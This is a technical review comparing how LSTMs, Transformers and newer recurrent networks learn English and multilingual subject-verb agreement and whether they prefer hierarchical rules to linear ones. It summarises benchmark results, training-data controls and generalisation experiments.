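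*Some additional experiments extending the tech report "Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities"* (Wolf, 2019) tested the first of these differences by cutting each sentence off at the masked verb and running BERT again. It also tested GPT on the same items. GPT has nearly the same design and size as BERT-Base, about 110 million parameters, but it reads only from left to right, like the LSTMs. It was trained on books.

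The table gives percentage accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences by number of attractors. The last row shows the best plain LSTM from Kuncoro and colleagues, whose test included "is" and "are".

| Model | Words available | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | All except the verb | 97 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| BERT-Base | Before the verb | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| BERT-Large | Before the verb | 78 | 78 | 76 | 78 |
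| GPT | Before the verb | 82 | 77 | 71 | 70 |
| LSTM, 350 units | Before the verb | 97 | 94 | 90 | 86 |

Without the later words, BERT-Base lost about 15 points. Like an LSTM, GPT became less accurate as attractors were added, and it was 15 to 19 points behind the small LSTM throughout. The last two rows don't by themselves show that recurrence is better for agreement, because the LSTM had learned from Wikipedia sentences like those in the test, with tags that revealed the number of some rare nouns, while GPT had learned from books.

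BERT's scores on the shortened sentences probably underestimate what it had learned, because it was trained almost entirely on complete sentences and a sentence that stops at the verb is unusual input. Its accuracy fell even on sentences where difficulty with hierarchy cannot explain the errors. BERT-Base dropped from 100% to 83% on simple template sentences, where no other noun can interfere. On nonce sentences without attractors, it dropped from 84% to 49%, which is no better than guessing.

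GPT is therefore the better test of how a Transformer does without later context. It scored 73% on the nonce sentences, about the same as the LSTM's 74%. On the template sentences, it beat Marvin and Linzen's LSTM on nine of the ten constructions, the exception again being the second clause. It scored 76% against that LSTM's 57% across a prepositional phrase, and 73% against 50% across an object relative clause.

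Wolf also let the later words count towards GPT's score, by comparing the probability of the verb together with everything after it:

P(verb, rest | words before) = P(verb | words before) × P(rest | words before, verb).

This made almost no difference on the Wikipedia sentences, where accuracy was 82%, 76%, 69% and 70% with one, two, three and four attractors. BERT's advantage thus came from using the words after the verb to predict it, which a left-to-right model cannot do. Wolf concluded that BERT's training objective, or the two-sided context that comes with it, may explain its success on sentences with attractors better than self-attention does.

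### Would more text have been enough for an LSTM?

BERT and GPT were trained on much more text than any LSTM in these studies, so it matters how much LSTMs improve with more data. Van Schijndel and colleagues tested this by training 125 LSTM language models. They used five sizes, from 100 to 1,600 units per layer, and five amounts of Wikipedia text, from 2 million to 80 million words, with five text samples for each combination.

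The models learned the basic rule quickly. Models trained on at least 10 million words were right over 99% of the time when the subject was next to its verb. Harder constructions improved less. Accuracy rose with model size only up to 400 units per layer. More training data helped from 2 million to 10 million words and from 20 million to 40 million, but there was no evidence of a gain from 40 million to 80 million. Accuracy levelled off at around 70% inside object relative clauses without "that".

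The LSTMs had trouble with "The authors laugh and have books", even though "have" is close to its subject and no attractor comes between them. Larger LSTMs did better when the first verb phrase was longer, as in "The authors know many different languages and have books". They had evidently learned something about the longer pattern that did not carry over to the shorter one, although the grammatical rule is the same.

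The researchers then estimated how much text an LSTM would need to match people. They assumed that every doubling of the text reduces errors by the same proportion. If the error rate is e and each doubling multiplies it by r, it is e·rᵏ after k doublings, and reaching a target error rate t takes

k = log(t/e) / log r

doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that an LSTM trained on 40 million words makes errors in 30% of cases, that people make errors in 15%, and that each doubling removes 8% of the remaining errors. Then k is about 8.3, and the LSTM would need nearly 13 billion words. The actual estimates were above 10 billion words for every construction on which the LSTMs were still behind people, and in the trillions for 99.99% accuracy on most constructions.

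These estimates are very unstable. For the distant second verb, the improvement between 20 and 40 million words implies that an LSTM would need 10 billion words to match people, but the improvement between 40 and 80 million implies 20 quadrillion. The evidence that improvement slows with more data is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate. Van Schijndel and colleagues called trillions of words impractical, but developers of Transformers have since used that many. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, for example, were trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

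The study also compared its LSTMs with the scores Wolf had published for GPT and for BERT without later context. On seven of the ten agreement constructions, the two Transformers did no better than the LSTMs. This seems to contradict the finding that GPT outperformed Marvin and Linzen's LSTM on nine of the ten.

The choice of verbs probably explains much of the difference. Van Schijndel and colleagues replaced the original verbs with "is", "was" and "has" and their plurals, so that even a model trained on little text would know both forms. The Transformers' scores came from the original, rarer verbs. Verb choice can have a large effect on an LSTM's score. The LSTM of Marvin and Linzen scored 94% on simple sentences with the original verbs, while LSTMs trained on about a ninth as much text scored over 99% with the common ones. The two groups of models were also scored differently, and the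 researchers acknowledged that the comparison was inexact.

### Agreement scores in 2025 and 2026

Most of the evidence up to this point concerned English. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 101 languages, with more than 128,000 minimal pairs. It is named after BLiMP, an English minimal-pair benchmark that covers 67 grammatical contrasts. MultiBLiMP covers only agreement, but includes person and gender as well as number.

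A program built the pairs from treebanks. It found a verb and its subject in a real sentence, then looked up another form of the verb to make an ungrammatical copy. The main difficulty was that agreement is optional in some languages. In the Turkish treebanks, 84% of verbs that follow a plural subject are singular, compared with 1% in Dutch, so a model that chooses the singular in Turkish has not made a mistake. The program discarded a type of agreement if the treebanks showed clearly that speakers do not follow it consistently.

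The largest models of each family scored between 96.0% and 99.5% in English. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion tied for the highest average across all languages, at 90.2%. Unlike BERT, these models read from left to right. Their scores are for whole sentences and combine cases with and without attractors, so they are not directly comparable to BERT's 97%.

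Attractors still have an effect. Jumelet and colleagues measured each model's margin,

ln P(grammatical sentence) − ln P(ungrammatical sentence),

and found that it was smaller when an attractor stood between subject and verb and larger when the intervening noun matched the subject. Distance alone did not reduce it. Linzen and colleagues had found much the same in their LSTM nine years earlier.

The amount of text in a language mattered more than the size of the model. Small models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language, averaged 93.8% over 70 languages, compared with 92.6% for the largest Llama 3 on the same languages. Newer models still do worse in languages with less text on the web. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, found that the best version of Gemma 4 averaged 98.9% in the seven languages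 with the most web text but 68.6% in the 36 with the least. English scores have little room to improve. Gemma 3 scored 98.7% with one billion parameters and 99.2% with 27 billion.

These figures are for models before post-training, the training that turns them into assistants. Post-training reduced Gemma 4's average in the seven best-supported languages from 98.9% to 91.8%. Some of this drop may come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet used a chat format only for the post-trained models. Most of the new errors were not attraction errors. Of the 43 English items that Gemma 4 got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, 37 had no attractor. In one of them, it gave "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the correct version with "remain".

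The test method can also change which model scores higher. When the researchers compared probabilities, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 79% across all languages and Gemma 4 scored 76%. When they asked the post-trained models directly which of two sentences was grammatical, Llama 3 scored 57% and Gemma 4 scored 82%.

Results from controlled sentences are similar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy of at least 90% in 115 of 128 pairings of a model with a template or similar test condition. The tests covered agreement and two other constructions in fifteen languages.

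Large pretrained Transformers can apply some knowledge of agreement to nouns they have never encountered with a singular or plural verb, but less accurately than to familiar nouns. Haley (2020), in *This is a BERT. Now there are several of them*, gave BERT-Base simple sentences with invented nouns, such as "the biks ___". Even with the words on both sides of the blank available, its accuracy was 87%, compared with 100% for real nouns. The spelling of "biks" suggests a plural, so this test partly measures knowledge of word endings. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, avoided that cue. They taught new nouns to two Qwen models that accept images, using pictures of one or several imaginary animals with captions that did not reveal the number. The models chose the right verb forms for these nouns more often than chance, even with three attractors,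 but less often than for real nouns, and their accuracy fell with each added attractor.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 studies of syntax in Transformers. Median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement in BLiMP. On BLiMP as a whole, left-to-right models scored about 9 points lower than models trained to predict missing words from the text on both sides, after adjusting for the amount of training text. Since BLiMP compares complete sentences, access to later words cannot fully explain the difference. The review suggests that two-sided training produces better representations of sentences, which fits Wolf's explanation of BERT's success. But its separate analysis of results from outside the benchmarks found no clear difference between the two kinds of model. The largest models in its BLiMP data were all left-to-right, so it is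 also unknown whether the difference persists at that size.

These results refute the expectation that attention cannot handle agreement. BERT's scores alone left some doubt because BERT also uses the words after the verb, but the left-to-right models of 2025 and 2026 predict the verb from the preceding words alone. Tran and colleagues had made a different claim, that an LSTM learns hierarchical structure better than a Transformer. None of these studies tested that claim by training both designs on the same text. BERT and GPT were trained on many times more text than the LSTMs, MultiBLiMP's main comparisons are among large Transformers, and Graichen and colleagues excluded studies that focused on recurrent networks.

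## Which architecture leads when both get the same training data?

When LSTMs and Transformers of about the same size are trained on the same text, neither has a clear lead on English agreement. Patil (2024), in *Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, trained 160 language models to compare the two designs. Among the models trained on unfiltered text, the LSTMs averaged 82.5% on six agreement tests and the Transformers averaged 82.9%. Newer recurrent designs have beaten Transformers by 2 to 4 points in experiments with little training text, but those are averages over all 67 BLiMP tests, only six of which cover subject-verb agreement.

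### What has to be equal

A fair comparison of architectures needs the same training text, because the choice of text affects scores even when the number of words is equal. In *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) trained one design on two different collections of 10 million words, and it scored 65.0% on BLiMP with one and 68.0% with the other.

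The tokenizer, which splits text into the words or word pieces that a model reads, can matter even more. In *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025) trained an LSTM on the same text with ten tokenizers, and its BLiMP score ranged from 60.7% to 66.1%. Perplexities also can't be compared across tokenizers, because perplexity is an average per word or word piece, and each tokenizer splits the text differently.

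The networks should also have similar numbers of parameters and the same training objective. Computation matters too, because one network may train on the same text more times than another. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that models trained with more computation scored higher on average, even though the challenge limited the number of training words.

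Tuning is the hardest condition to equalise. Using the same learning rate for both architectures may favour one of them, so it is better to put equal effort into finding good settings for each.

Pretrained models meet almost none of these conditions, because their developers use different text, tokenizers and amounts of computation. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), a study of agreement attraction, excluded LSTMs because it was unclear whether comparing them with recent large Transformers would be meaningful.

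The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, comes closer to equal training data. Its text-only tracks limit training to 10 million or 100 million words, because children encounter fewer than 100 million by the age of 13. But since 2024 teams have been free to choose their own text, so the rankings reflect that choice as well as architecture.

### Removing the evidence for a rule

Patil used the Wikipedia text of Gulordava and colleagues, reduced to about 66 million words. The LSTMs had two layers and 68.0 million parameters, and the Transformers had eight layers and 67.2 million parameters. Both used the same whole-word vocabulary and went through the text 40 times. Patil trained every version from five random starting points and, from each run, kept the checkpoint that best predicted separate validation text.

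The study also tested whether the models could apply a rule to constructions absent from their training data. A model trained on ordinary text may have learned agreement across prepositional phrases from direct examples. In Filtered Corpus Training, researchers remove all sentences with a particular construction and train a new model on the rest. To do well on the missing construction, the model has to generalise from other sentences.

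Patil built 15 such filters, three of them for subject-verb agreement. The first removed sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". The second removed sentences with a relative clause in that position, as in "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer". The third removed every sentence in which a noun from BLiMP's four plain agreement tests was a subject, so the models had to learn from other uses whether those nouns were singular or plural. All the training sets had the same number of lines. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after filtering.

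| Agreement test | LSTM, full text | LSTM, filtered | Transformer, full text | Transformer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across a prepositional phrase | 81.3 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 74.2 |
| Across a relative clause | 69.3 | 61.0 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Plain agreement (average of four tests) | 86.0 | 82.2 | 86.4 | 80.0 |

When trained on the full text, the LSTM and the Transformer scored within a point of each other in every row. Filtering the text widened the gap, but neither model was consistently better. Without prepositional phrases in the training text, the Transformer lost 8 points and the LSTM lost 23. The LSTM did slightly better on nouns that had never appeared as subjects in its training text. Relative clauses were equally hard for both.

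Removing prepositional phrases from the training text also lowered the LSTM's accuracy on relative clauses from 69.3% to 61.9%, while the Transformer's fell by less than a percentage point. The LSTM had apparently relied on prepositional phrases to learn agreement across other material. Tran and colleagues' account would predict the opposite, since a network that is better at learning hierarchy should depend less on examples of one construction. However, this is only one construction, and the filter changed the training text a lot, removing 18.5% of the original sentences, compared with 2.8% for the relative-clause filter.

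When run on the grammatical test sentences, the filter for prepositional phrases caught 99.5% and the filter for relative clauses caught 94.4%, so a few examples of each construction probably remained in the training text.

Averaged over all the training sets and all 67 BLiMP tests, the LSTMs scored 70.4% and the Transformers 71.9%. On the constructions that each filter had removed, the averages were 66.7% and 68.8%. The second difference is larger, but only the first was statistically significant (p = 0.26 for the second). This is because the Transformers' small overall lead was very consistent across training sets, whereas the results on the removed constructions varied widely between the 15 filters.

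Patil concluded that the two designs generalise equally well from indirect evidence. The data are also compatible with a small advantage for Transformers. In a regression over all the tests, filtering lowered their scores by 0.45 points less than it lowered those of LSTMs, a statistically significant but very small difference. Both designs used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

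### Better prediction without better agreement

The Transformers were better at predicting text. Their perplexity was lower on every training set and averaged 47.1, compared with 53.6 for the LSTMs. This means they gave the actual next word about 14% more probability on average (53.6 / 47.1 ≈ 1.14).

A gap of that size can exist without any difference in agreement, because agreement affects very few words. Suppose, for illustration, that one word in 20 is a verb that shows number, and that 5% of those verbs come after an attractor. The hard cases are then one word in 400. A model that guesses the number of these verbs gives the right form half the probability that a perfect model would, which adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss on each one. Its perplexity rises by a factor of

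exp(0.69 / 400) ≈ 1.0017,

or less than 0.2%. A model could therefore fail completely on attractors with almost no effect on its perplexity. Most of the 14% gap must come from other aspects of prediction, probably including the choice of content words.

In 2025, Haller and colleagues found a similar mismatch between perplexity and test scores within a single architecture. Changing the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training, lowered perplexity from 11.2 to 8.0. But the average score on a set of language tests rose only from 35.8 to 36.2, less than the variation between runs.

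In the 2018 comparison, the LSTM had a perplexity 3% lower than the Transformer's and was clearly better at agreement. That small difference in perplexity is unlikely to explain the LSTM's lead, since Patil's Transformers had a 14% advantage in perplexity but almost none in agreement.

### How newer recurrent networks differ from an LSTM

An LSTM's gates depend on its previous hidden state, so it must process a training text one word at a time. Several newer recurrent designs avoid this by computing their gates from the current input alone. This makes the updates simple enough to calculate in parallel across all positions during training, which removes much of the Transformer's speed advantage.

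The xLSTM, a 2024 revision of the LSTM, includes a version called mLSTM that also replaces the memory vector with a matrix. At word t, the matrix C changes as follows:

Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ

Here v is a vector with the information to store, and k is a vector that serves as its address. The forget gate f determines how much of the old memory remains, and the input gate i determines how strongly the network stores the new item. To retrieve information, the network multiplies the matrix by a query vector q. Apart from a scaling step and an output gate, the result is

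Cₜqₜ = Σ wₛvₛ, where wₛ = (fₛ₊₁ ⋯ fₜ) · iₛ · (kₛ · qₜ),

with the sum running over all words s up to t.

In "The keys to the cabinet", the network could store "plural" at an address for subjects and "singular" at an address for nouns inside a prepositional phrase. Just before the verb, a query for the subject would then retrieve "plural", even though "cabinet" came later. This does not show that training produces such addresses.

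Self-attention also computes a weighted sum of vectors, with weights that depend on how well each k matches q. But a Transformer keeps the vectors for every word, while an mLSTM adds them into one fixed-size matrix. With vectors of 64 numbers, the matrix has 4,096 entries, so it holds much more than an LSTM's 64-number state but still has to compress a long text. An mLSTM therefore stores information as a recurrent network does but retrieves it much as attention does. Haller and colleagues describe it as a form of linear attention, so called because the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than to its square.

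HGRN2 and Mamba are two other designs of this kind. The forget gates in HGRN2 have a minimum value that increases from the lower layers to the upper ones, so the lower layers can forget quickly and handle nearby words, while the upper ones retain information for longer. HGRN2 also has a larger state than its predecessor, HGRN, without additional parameters. Mamba comes from state space models, networks that update a state by linear equations, and the current word determines how much information Mamba keeps or passes on.

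### Recurrent networks with 10 million words

In *BABYHGRN*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024) compared these designs with an LSTM and a Transformer. All five models had 300 to 360 million parameters and learned from the same 10 million words. The researchers tried four learning rates for each model and reported the best result from five passes over the text.

| Model | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 62.3% |
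| Transformer | 62.6% |
| Mamba | 64.4% |
| xLSTM | 64.7% |
| HGRN2 | 67.1% |

The LSTM and the Transformer again performed almost equally well, and the three newer designs did better than both. These three have larger memories than an LSTM, so the result does not fit the idea that recurrence is useful because it forces tight compression. But the designs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that idea properly.

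All five networks did best with the highest learning rate tested, so a still higher one might have changed their ranking. The scores are also low. In the 2025 comparison by Păpușoi and Nisioi, a model that predicted each word from only the preceding one scored 62.7% after training on 10 million words from the same competition, matching the Transformer and the LSTM in the table. With scores this low, a difference of a few points may reflect knowledge of common word combinations rather than of sentence structure.

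The final version of HGRN2, called BabyHGRN, scored 72.1% with 10 million words and 77.5% with 100 million. BabyLlama, the better of the two Transformers that the competition provided for comparison, scored 69.8% and 73.1%. But BabyHGRN had more parameters than the HGRN2 in the table and trained on different text. It also learned partly from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, a technique called distillation. Without distillation, it scored 69.4% and 74.5%, slightly below BabyLlama at 10 million words but still above it at 100 million.

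The same researchers ran a more controlled test in 2025. They took a standard Transformer, replaced self-attention with an mLSTM and kept the rest of the design as similar as possible. They adjusted the number of layers to keep the parameter counts close and tried three learning rates for each version. After training on 100 million words, the recurrent version, BLaLM, scored 74.5% on BLiMP and the Transformer scored 72.4%.

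When trained on 10 million words, BLaLM averaged 36.0 over six measures and the Transformer averaged 32.3. Almost all of that lead came from one test of tracking objects as their state changes, on which BLaLM scored 40.9% and the Transformer 18.1%. The averages imply BLiMP scores of about 66.7% for BLaLM and 64.9% for the Transformer, again a difference of about 2 points.

This is the best evidence that a form of recurrence can improve grammatical accuracy when text is scarce, but a BLiMP average is a weak measure of agreement. If one model were 10 points better on all six agreement tests and equal on the other 61, its average would be only 0.9 points higher. A 2-point lead could come entirely from other constructions. Haller and colleagues also found that adding attention over a limited window of nearby words improved BLaLM, so recurrence and attention may work best together.

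### A Transformer far ahead, and a flaw in the scoring

Păpușoi and Nisioi found a much larger gap in the other direction. They compared simple statistical models, LSTMs and GPT-BERT, the Transformer design that won the 2024 competition. The table gives the range of BLiMP scores for models trained on 10 million words of the competition's text.

| Model | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word frequency | 65.4–66.3% |
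| n-gram models (two to six words) | 62.7–63.4% |
| LSTM, 39 million parameters | 60.7–66.1% |
| GPT-BERT | 78.7–79.6% |

GPT-BERT's lead of at least 12 points can't be attributed to attention alone. GPT-BERT was trained to predict the next word and to fill in masked words, while the LSTM was trained only to predict the next word. GPT-BERT also scored about 17 points higher than the BabyHGRN study's Transformer, which was trained on the same amount of BabyLM text. This gap between two Transformers is far larger than the gap between the Transformer and the recurrent networks in the BabyHGRN study.

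*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-BERT were the best left-to-right models in both text tracks of the 2025 competition. The recursive Transformers in the title reuse layers, as the Universal Transformer does.

Surprisingly, a baseline that adds up how common the words in a sentence are, ignoring their order, beat every n-gram model in the table and nearly matched or beat every LSTM. Păpușoi and Nisioi traced its success to a flaw in the scoring. In 22 of the 67 BLiMP tests, the two sentences of each pair consist of the same words in a different order, as in "Roger has noticed whose rivers?" and "Whose has Roger noticed rivers?". Any method that ignores order gives both the same score, and the competition's software counted ties as correct.

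The baseline therefore got 100% on those 22 tests without distinguishing anything. On the other 45 it averaged 49.8%, which is chance. Together these give its published score:

(22 × 100 + 45 × 49.8) / 67 ≈ 66.3.

If ties counted as half correct, the total would be 49.9%. The 2025 version of the software still counted ties as correct, so a dummy model that gave both items in every pair the same score got 100%.

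The flaw matters much less for LSTMs and Transformers, which take word order into account and seldom give two sentences exactly the same probability. It doesn't directly affect the subject-verb agreement pairs, which differ in the form of a word, such as "doesn't" and "don't". But the flaw makes the word-frequency score useless as a baseline for BLiMP as a whole.

Păpușoi and Nisioi report separate scores for agreement between a determiner and its noun ("those couches", not "those couch"). GPT-BERT scored 97.8%, an n-gram model 93.4% and the LSTM 83.3%. The two words are usually adjacent in this test, so a model needs only a short window of text to get the agreement right, and the LSTM's lower score does not indicate difficulty with hierarchy.

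### No newer test on agreement itself

A search of preprints from June 2025 to November 2026 found no study that trained recurrent networks and Transformers on the same text and compared their subject-verb agreement. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026), which examines how networks learn agreement from artificial sentences, trained only small Transformers. *Attention by Synchronization in Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) trained two versions of a network, neither of them recurrent in the way an LSTM is, on 40,000 artificial sentences like "The keys on the table are". The version with ordinary attention reached 87.7%, and the version that computes attention weights with simulated oscillators reached 88.8%, partly because the oscillators also carried information about word position.

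## Does either architecture prefer hierarchical rules to linear ones?

Neither recurrence nor self-attention alone makes a network prefer hierarchical rules. When the training sentences fit both "agree with the nearest noun" and "agree with the subject", standard recurrent networks learn the nearest-noun rule almost every time. Transformers have learned sometimes one rule and sometimes the other, depending on the length of training, the training objective and the training sentences.

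Preference is easy to confuse with two other abilities. The claim that an architecture "models hierarchy better" can mean any of the following:

- It can represent the hierarchical rule, so some setting of its weights would carry the rule out.
- It learns the rule from ordinary text.
- It prefers the rule when the training data fit a linear rule equally well.

Tran and colleagues tested whether networks learn agreement from ordinary text. But their explanation, that compression pushes an LSTM towards hierarchical structure, is about which rules an LSTM prefers. A network can learn a rule from plenty of evidence without preferring that rule when the evidence is ambiguous.

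### What can each design represent?

Theorists often study nesting with strings of brackets. The sentence "The keys that the man the dogs chase carries are missing" has three subjects (keys, man, dogs), and their verbs follow in reverse order (chase, carries, are). If square brackets stand for plural and round ones for singular, the subjects and verbs form the string [ ( [ ] ) ]. Choosing the right verb form is then the same problem as choosing the right closing bracket.

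Hahn proved in 2020 that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot solve this problem for strings of unlimited length and depth. But *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (Ginn, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Yao and colleagues that self-attention can learn nested languages of limited depth, and adds that people rarely embed clauses more than three or four times. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), Murty, Sharma and colleagues trained Transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks became better at closing brackets in arrangements absent from their training data long after their accuracy on familiar arrangements had levelled off.

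The formal limit therefore cannot explain errors on "The keys to the cabinet", which has no nested clause. It also gives LSTMs no advantage, because an LSTM with finite-precision numbers has a fixed number of possible states, which by Chomsky's argument is not enough for unlimited nesting.

Training on unambiguous examples shows that both architectures can represent hierarchical rules of the kind these tests use. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) on sentences that fit only one of the two agreement rules. It reached 91% accuracy whichever rule the sentences supported. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained Transformers to turn statements into questions, adding 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to 100,000 that fit both rules. The Transformers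 soon chose the right auxiliary in every new question.

### What do they learn from ordinary text?

Patil found that LSTMs and Transformers trained on the same text score almost equally well on agreement. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, compared the two architectures on other rules that depend on structure. They trained both on 10 million to 100 million words of text resembling what children hear and read, and tuned the settings for each.

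After training on 100 million words, the Transformers chose the grammatical sentence in 73.1% of pairs that tested reflexive pronouns such as "herself", and the LSTMs in 75.9%. On yes/no questions such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?", the Transformers scored 51.9% and the LSTMs 45.1%. Guessing would give 50%, so neither design had learned to form such questions reliably. Yang and colleagues also removed the sentences that directly demonstrate each rule from training sets of up to 50 million words, but this had no consistent effect. They did not test agreement.

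### Training sentences that fit both rules

Ordinary text contains some sentences with attractors, so a network trained on it may learn the hierarchical rule from those examples rather than because its architecture prefers that rule. To measure preference, researchers have to remove such sentences from the training data.

McCoy and colleagues did this with tense reinflection, a task in which the network rewrites a past-tense sentence in the present. English past-tense verbs are usually the same in the singular and the plural, so the input verb does not reveal whether the present-tense verb should be singular or plural. These two examples come from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which uses the same task.

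| Use | Sentence to convert | Agree with the nearest noun | Agree with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | My zebra behind the peacock smiled | smiles | smiles |
| Test | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled | smile (wrong) | smiles |

In training, "zebra" and "peacock" are both singular, so either rule gives "smiles". In the test sentence, "peacocks" is an attractor, so the rules give different verbs. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule gets 100% of the test verbs right, while one that always follows the linear rule gets 0%, so a score near zero doesn't indicate guessing.

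The sentences came from a small artificial grammar with about 75 words. In half of the 100,000 training examples, the network only had to copy a past-tense sentence. These could include sentences like "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", which made the construction familiar without showing which noun controls the verb.

### Recurrent networks and trees

McCoy and colleagues tested three types of encoder-decoder network, like those used in machine translation: simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs. Each type had either no attention or one of two kinds of attention over the encoder's states. They trained each of the nine versions 100 times and reported the median score. The simple recurrent network without attention failed even on the kinds of sentence it was trained on. The other eight scored between 0% and 4% on the test sentences, so they almost always made the verb agree with the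 nearest noun.

The LSTM and the GRU without attention scored 4%, which is strong evidence against the idea that compression leads to hierarchy. Without attention, the decoder receives the whole input as a single vector, the bottleneck that Tran and colleagues thought would help networks learn hierarchical rules.

A network that computed along the branches of a syntax tree did much better, scoring 94%. Its encoder combined the vectors of neighbouring words or phrases, from single words up to the whole sentence, and its decoder reversed the process. This design did not force the high score, because the same network learned the nearest-noun rule with 99% accuracy when the training data required it.

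The tree-based network had also received correct syntax trees, which the others had not. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the trees, McCoy and colleagues gave the ordinary GRU the trees as brackets in its text, and gave the tree-based network uniformly shaped trees that ignored the grammar.

| Network | Without correct trees | With correct trees |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 4% | 0% (as brackets) |
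| Tree-based GRU | 7% (uniform trees) | 94% |

Only the combination worked. Kuncoro and colleagues had similarly found that bracketed trees did not help an ordinary LSTM with difficult cases in Wikipedia sentences.

Networks that have to discover the trees themselves have done poorly. The Ordered Neurons LSTM updates its memory to imitate a hierarchy of phrases, but it scored 5%. Ginn tested a Tree Transformer, which learns to group neighbouring words and lets each word attend mainly to others in its group. After training on 2,400 sentences that fit both rules, it had to judge whether a sentence contained an agreement error. Its F1 score was 66.1 out of 100, compared with 67.4 for an ordinary Transformer of the same type. With clauses nested more than eight deep on average, both scored about 56. When Ginn trained the same design on ordinary English text, it hardly ever treated a relative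 clause as a unit.

Small details of a recurrent network can affect which rule it follows when forming questions. The hierarchical rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and the linear rule is to move the first auxiliary. A GRU with one kind of attention followed the hierarchical rule 78% of the time, while an LSTM with the same attention did so only 5% of the time. Limiting the values in the LSTM's memory to between −1 and 1, as a GRU does, raised its score to 43%. However, the GRU that scored 78% on questions scored 0% on agreement. McCoy and colleagues concluded that it had no general preference for hierarchy, only some other bias that happened to favour the hierarchical rule in questions.

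### Why did early Transformers choose the linear rule?

Petty and Frank (2021) gave Transformers the same kind of test in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*. They trained ten small three-layer Transformers and compared them with LSTMs and GRUs. Every architecture made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

Two other tasks seemed to favour recurrent networks. In question formation, the Transformers' median score was 0.03%, compared with 32.9% for GRUs with one type of attention. In a task that required finding the noun that "himself" or "herself" refers to, LSTMs without attention followed the hierarchical rule 65.8% of the time, while Transformers mostly chose the nearest noun. Petty and Frank concluded that Transformers prefer linear rules even more strongly than recurrent networks do.

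Murty and colleagues argued that such experiments had ended too soon. Researchers often stop training when accuracy on new sentences of a familiar kind no longer improves. But a network that follows the linear rule also gets those sentences right, so its accuracy can reach 100% before it has learned anything about hierarchy. When Murty and colleagues kept training for 300,000 steps, average accuracy on the agreement test rose from a little under 50% at the usual stopping point to about 80%, and some of the ten runs were nearly perfect. They called this delayed change structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks can begin to generalise long after they have fitted their training data.

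Transformers of intermediate depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones seldom or never did. Murty and colleagues measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each network's internal computation. The networks with the best depth had the most tree-like computations. But the trees that best fit the unsuccessful networks also resembled the correct syntax, so finding a trace of the right structure inside a network does not show that it will apply the hierarchical rule.

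The two studies must differ in more than how long they trained their models. At the usual stopping point, Murty and colleagues' Transformers were already right almost half of the time, whereas Petty and Frank's almost always made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

### What does the network learn to predict?

Another difference was the training objective. Petty and Frank trained encoder-decoder networks to produce the output sentence. Murty and colleagues trained language models on the input and output as one text. If the input has k words and the two together have n, the language model minimises

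−Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to n.

The encoder-decoder network minimises only the terms from k + 1 to n, so it must use the input but need not predict it.

Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks. Only language modelling led to high scores on all five tasks. On tense reinflection, its average score over five runs was about 75%, and some runs reached 100%. The objective also matters for recurrent networks. GRUs followed the hierarchical rule in question formation when trained as language models, but not when trained only to produce the output.

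The case is less clear for agreement. Ahuja and colleagues' encoder-decoder Transformers also scored well on tense reinflection, although the researchers suspect that these networks were not really following the hierarchical rule. Petty and Frank's Transformers had failed on the same task, but they were much smaller and stopped training early, so the training objective may not explain the difference in results.

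Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar is a simpler account of whole sentences, even if "agree with the nearest noun" is simpler as a rule for one verb. A hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and reuse it before and after the verb. They tested the idea by writing grammars of both kinds and comparing how probable each was given the training sentences:

P(grammar | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | grammar) × P(grammar).

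The last term is larger for simpler grammars. Transformers tended to follow the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar was more probable, but did not in a case where the linear grammar was more probable. This is a correlation between the networks' behaviour and a calculation about grammars, so it does not show that the networks make a similar trade-off.

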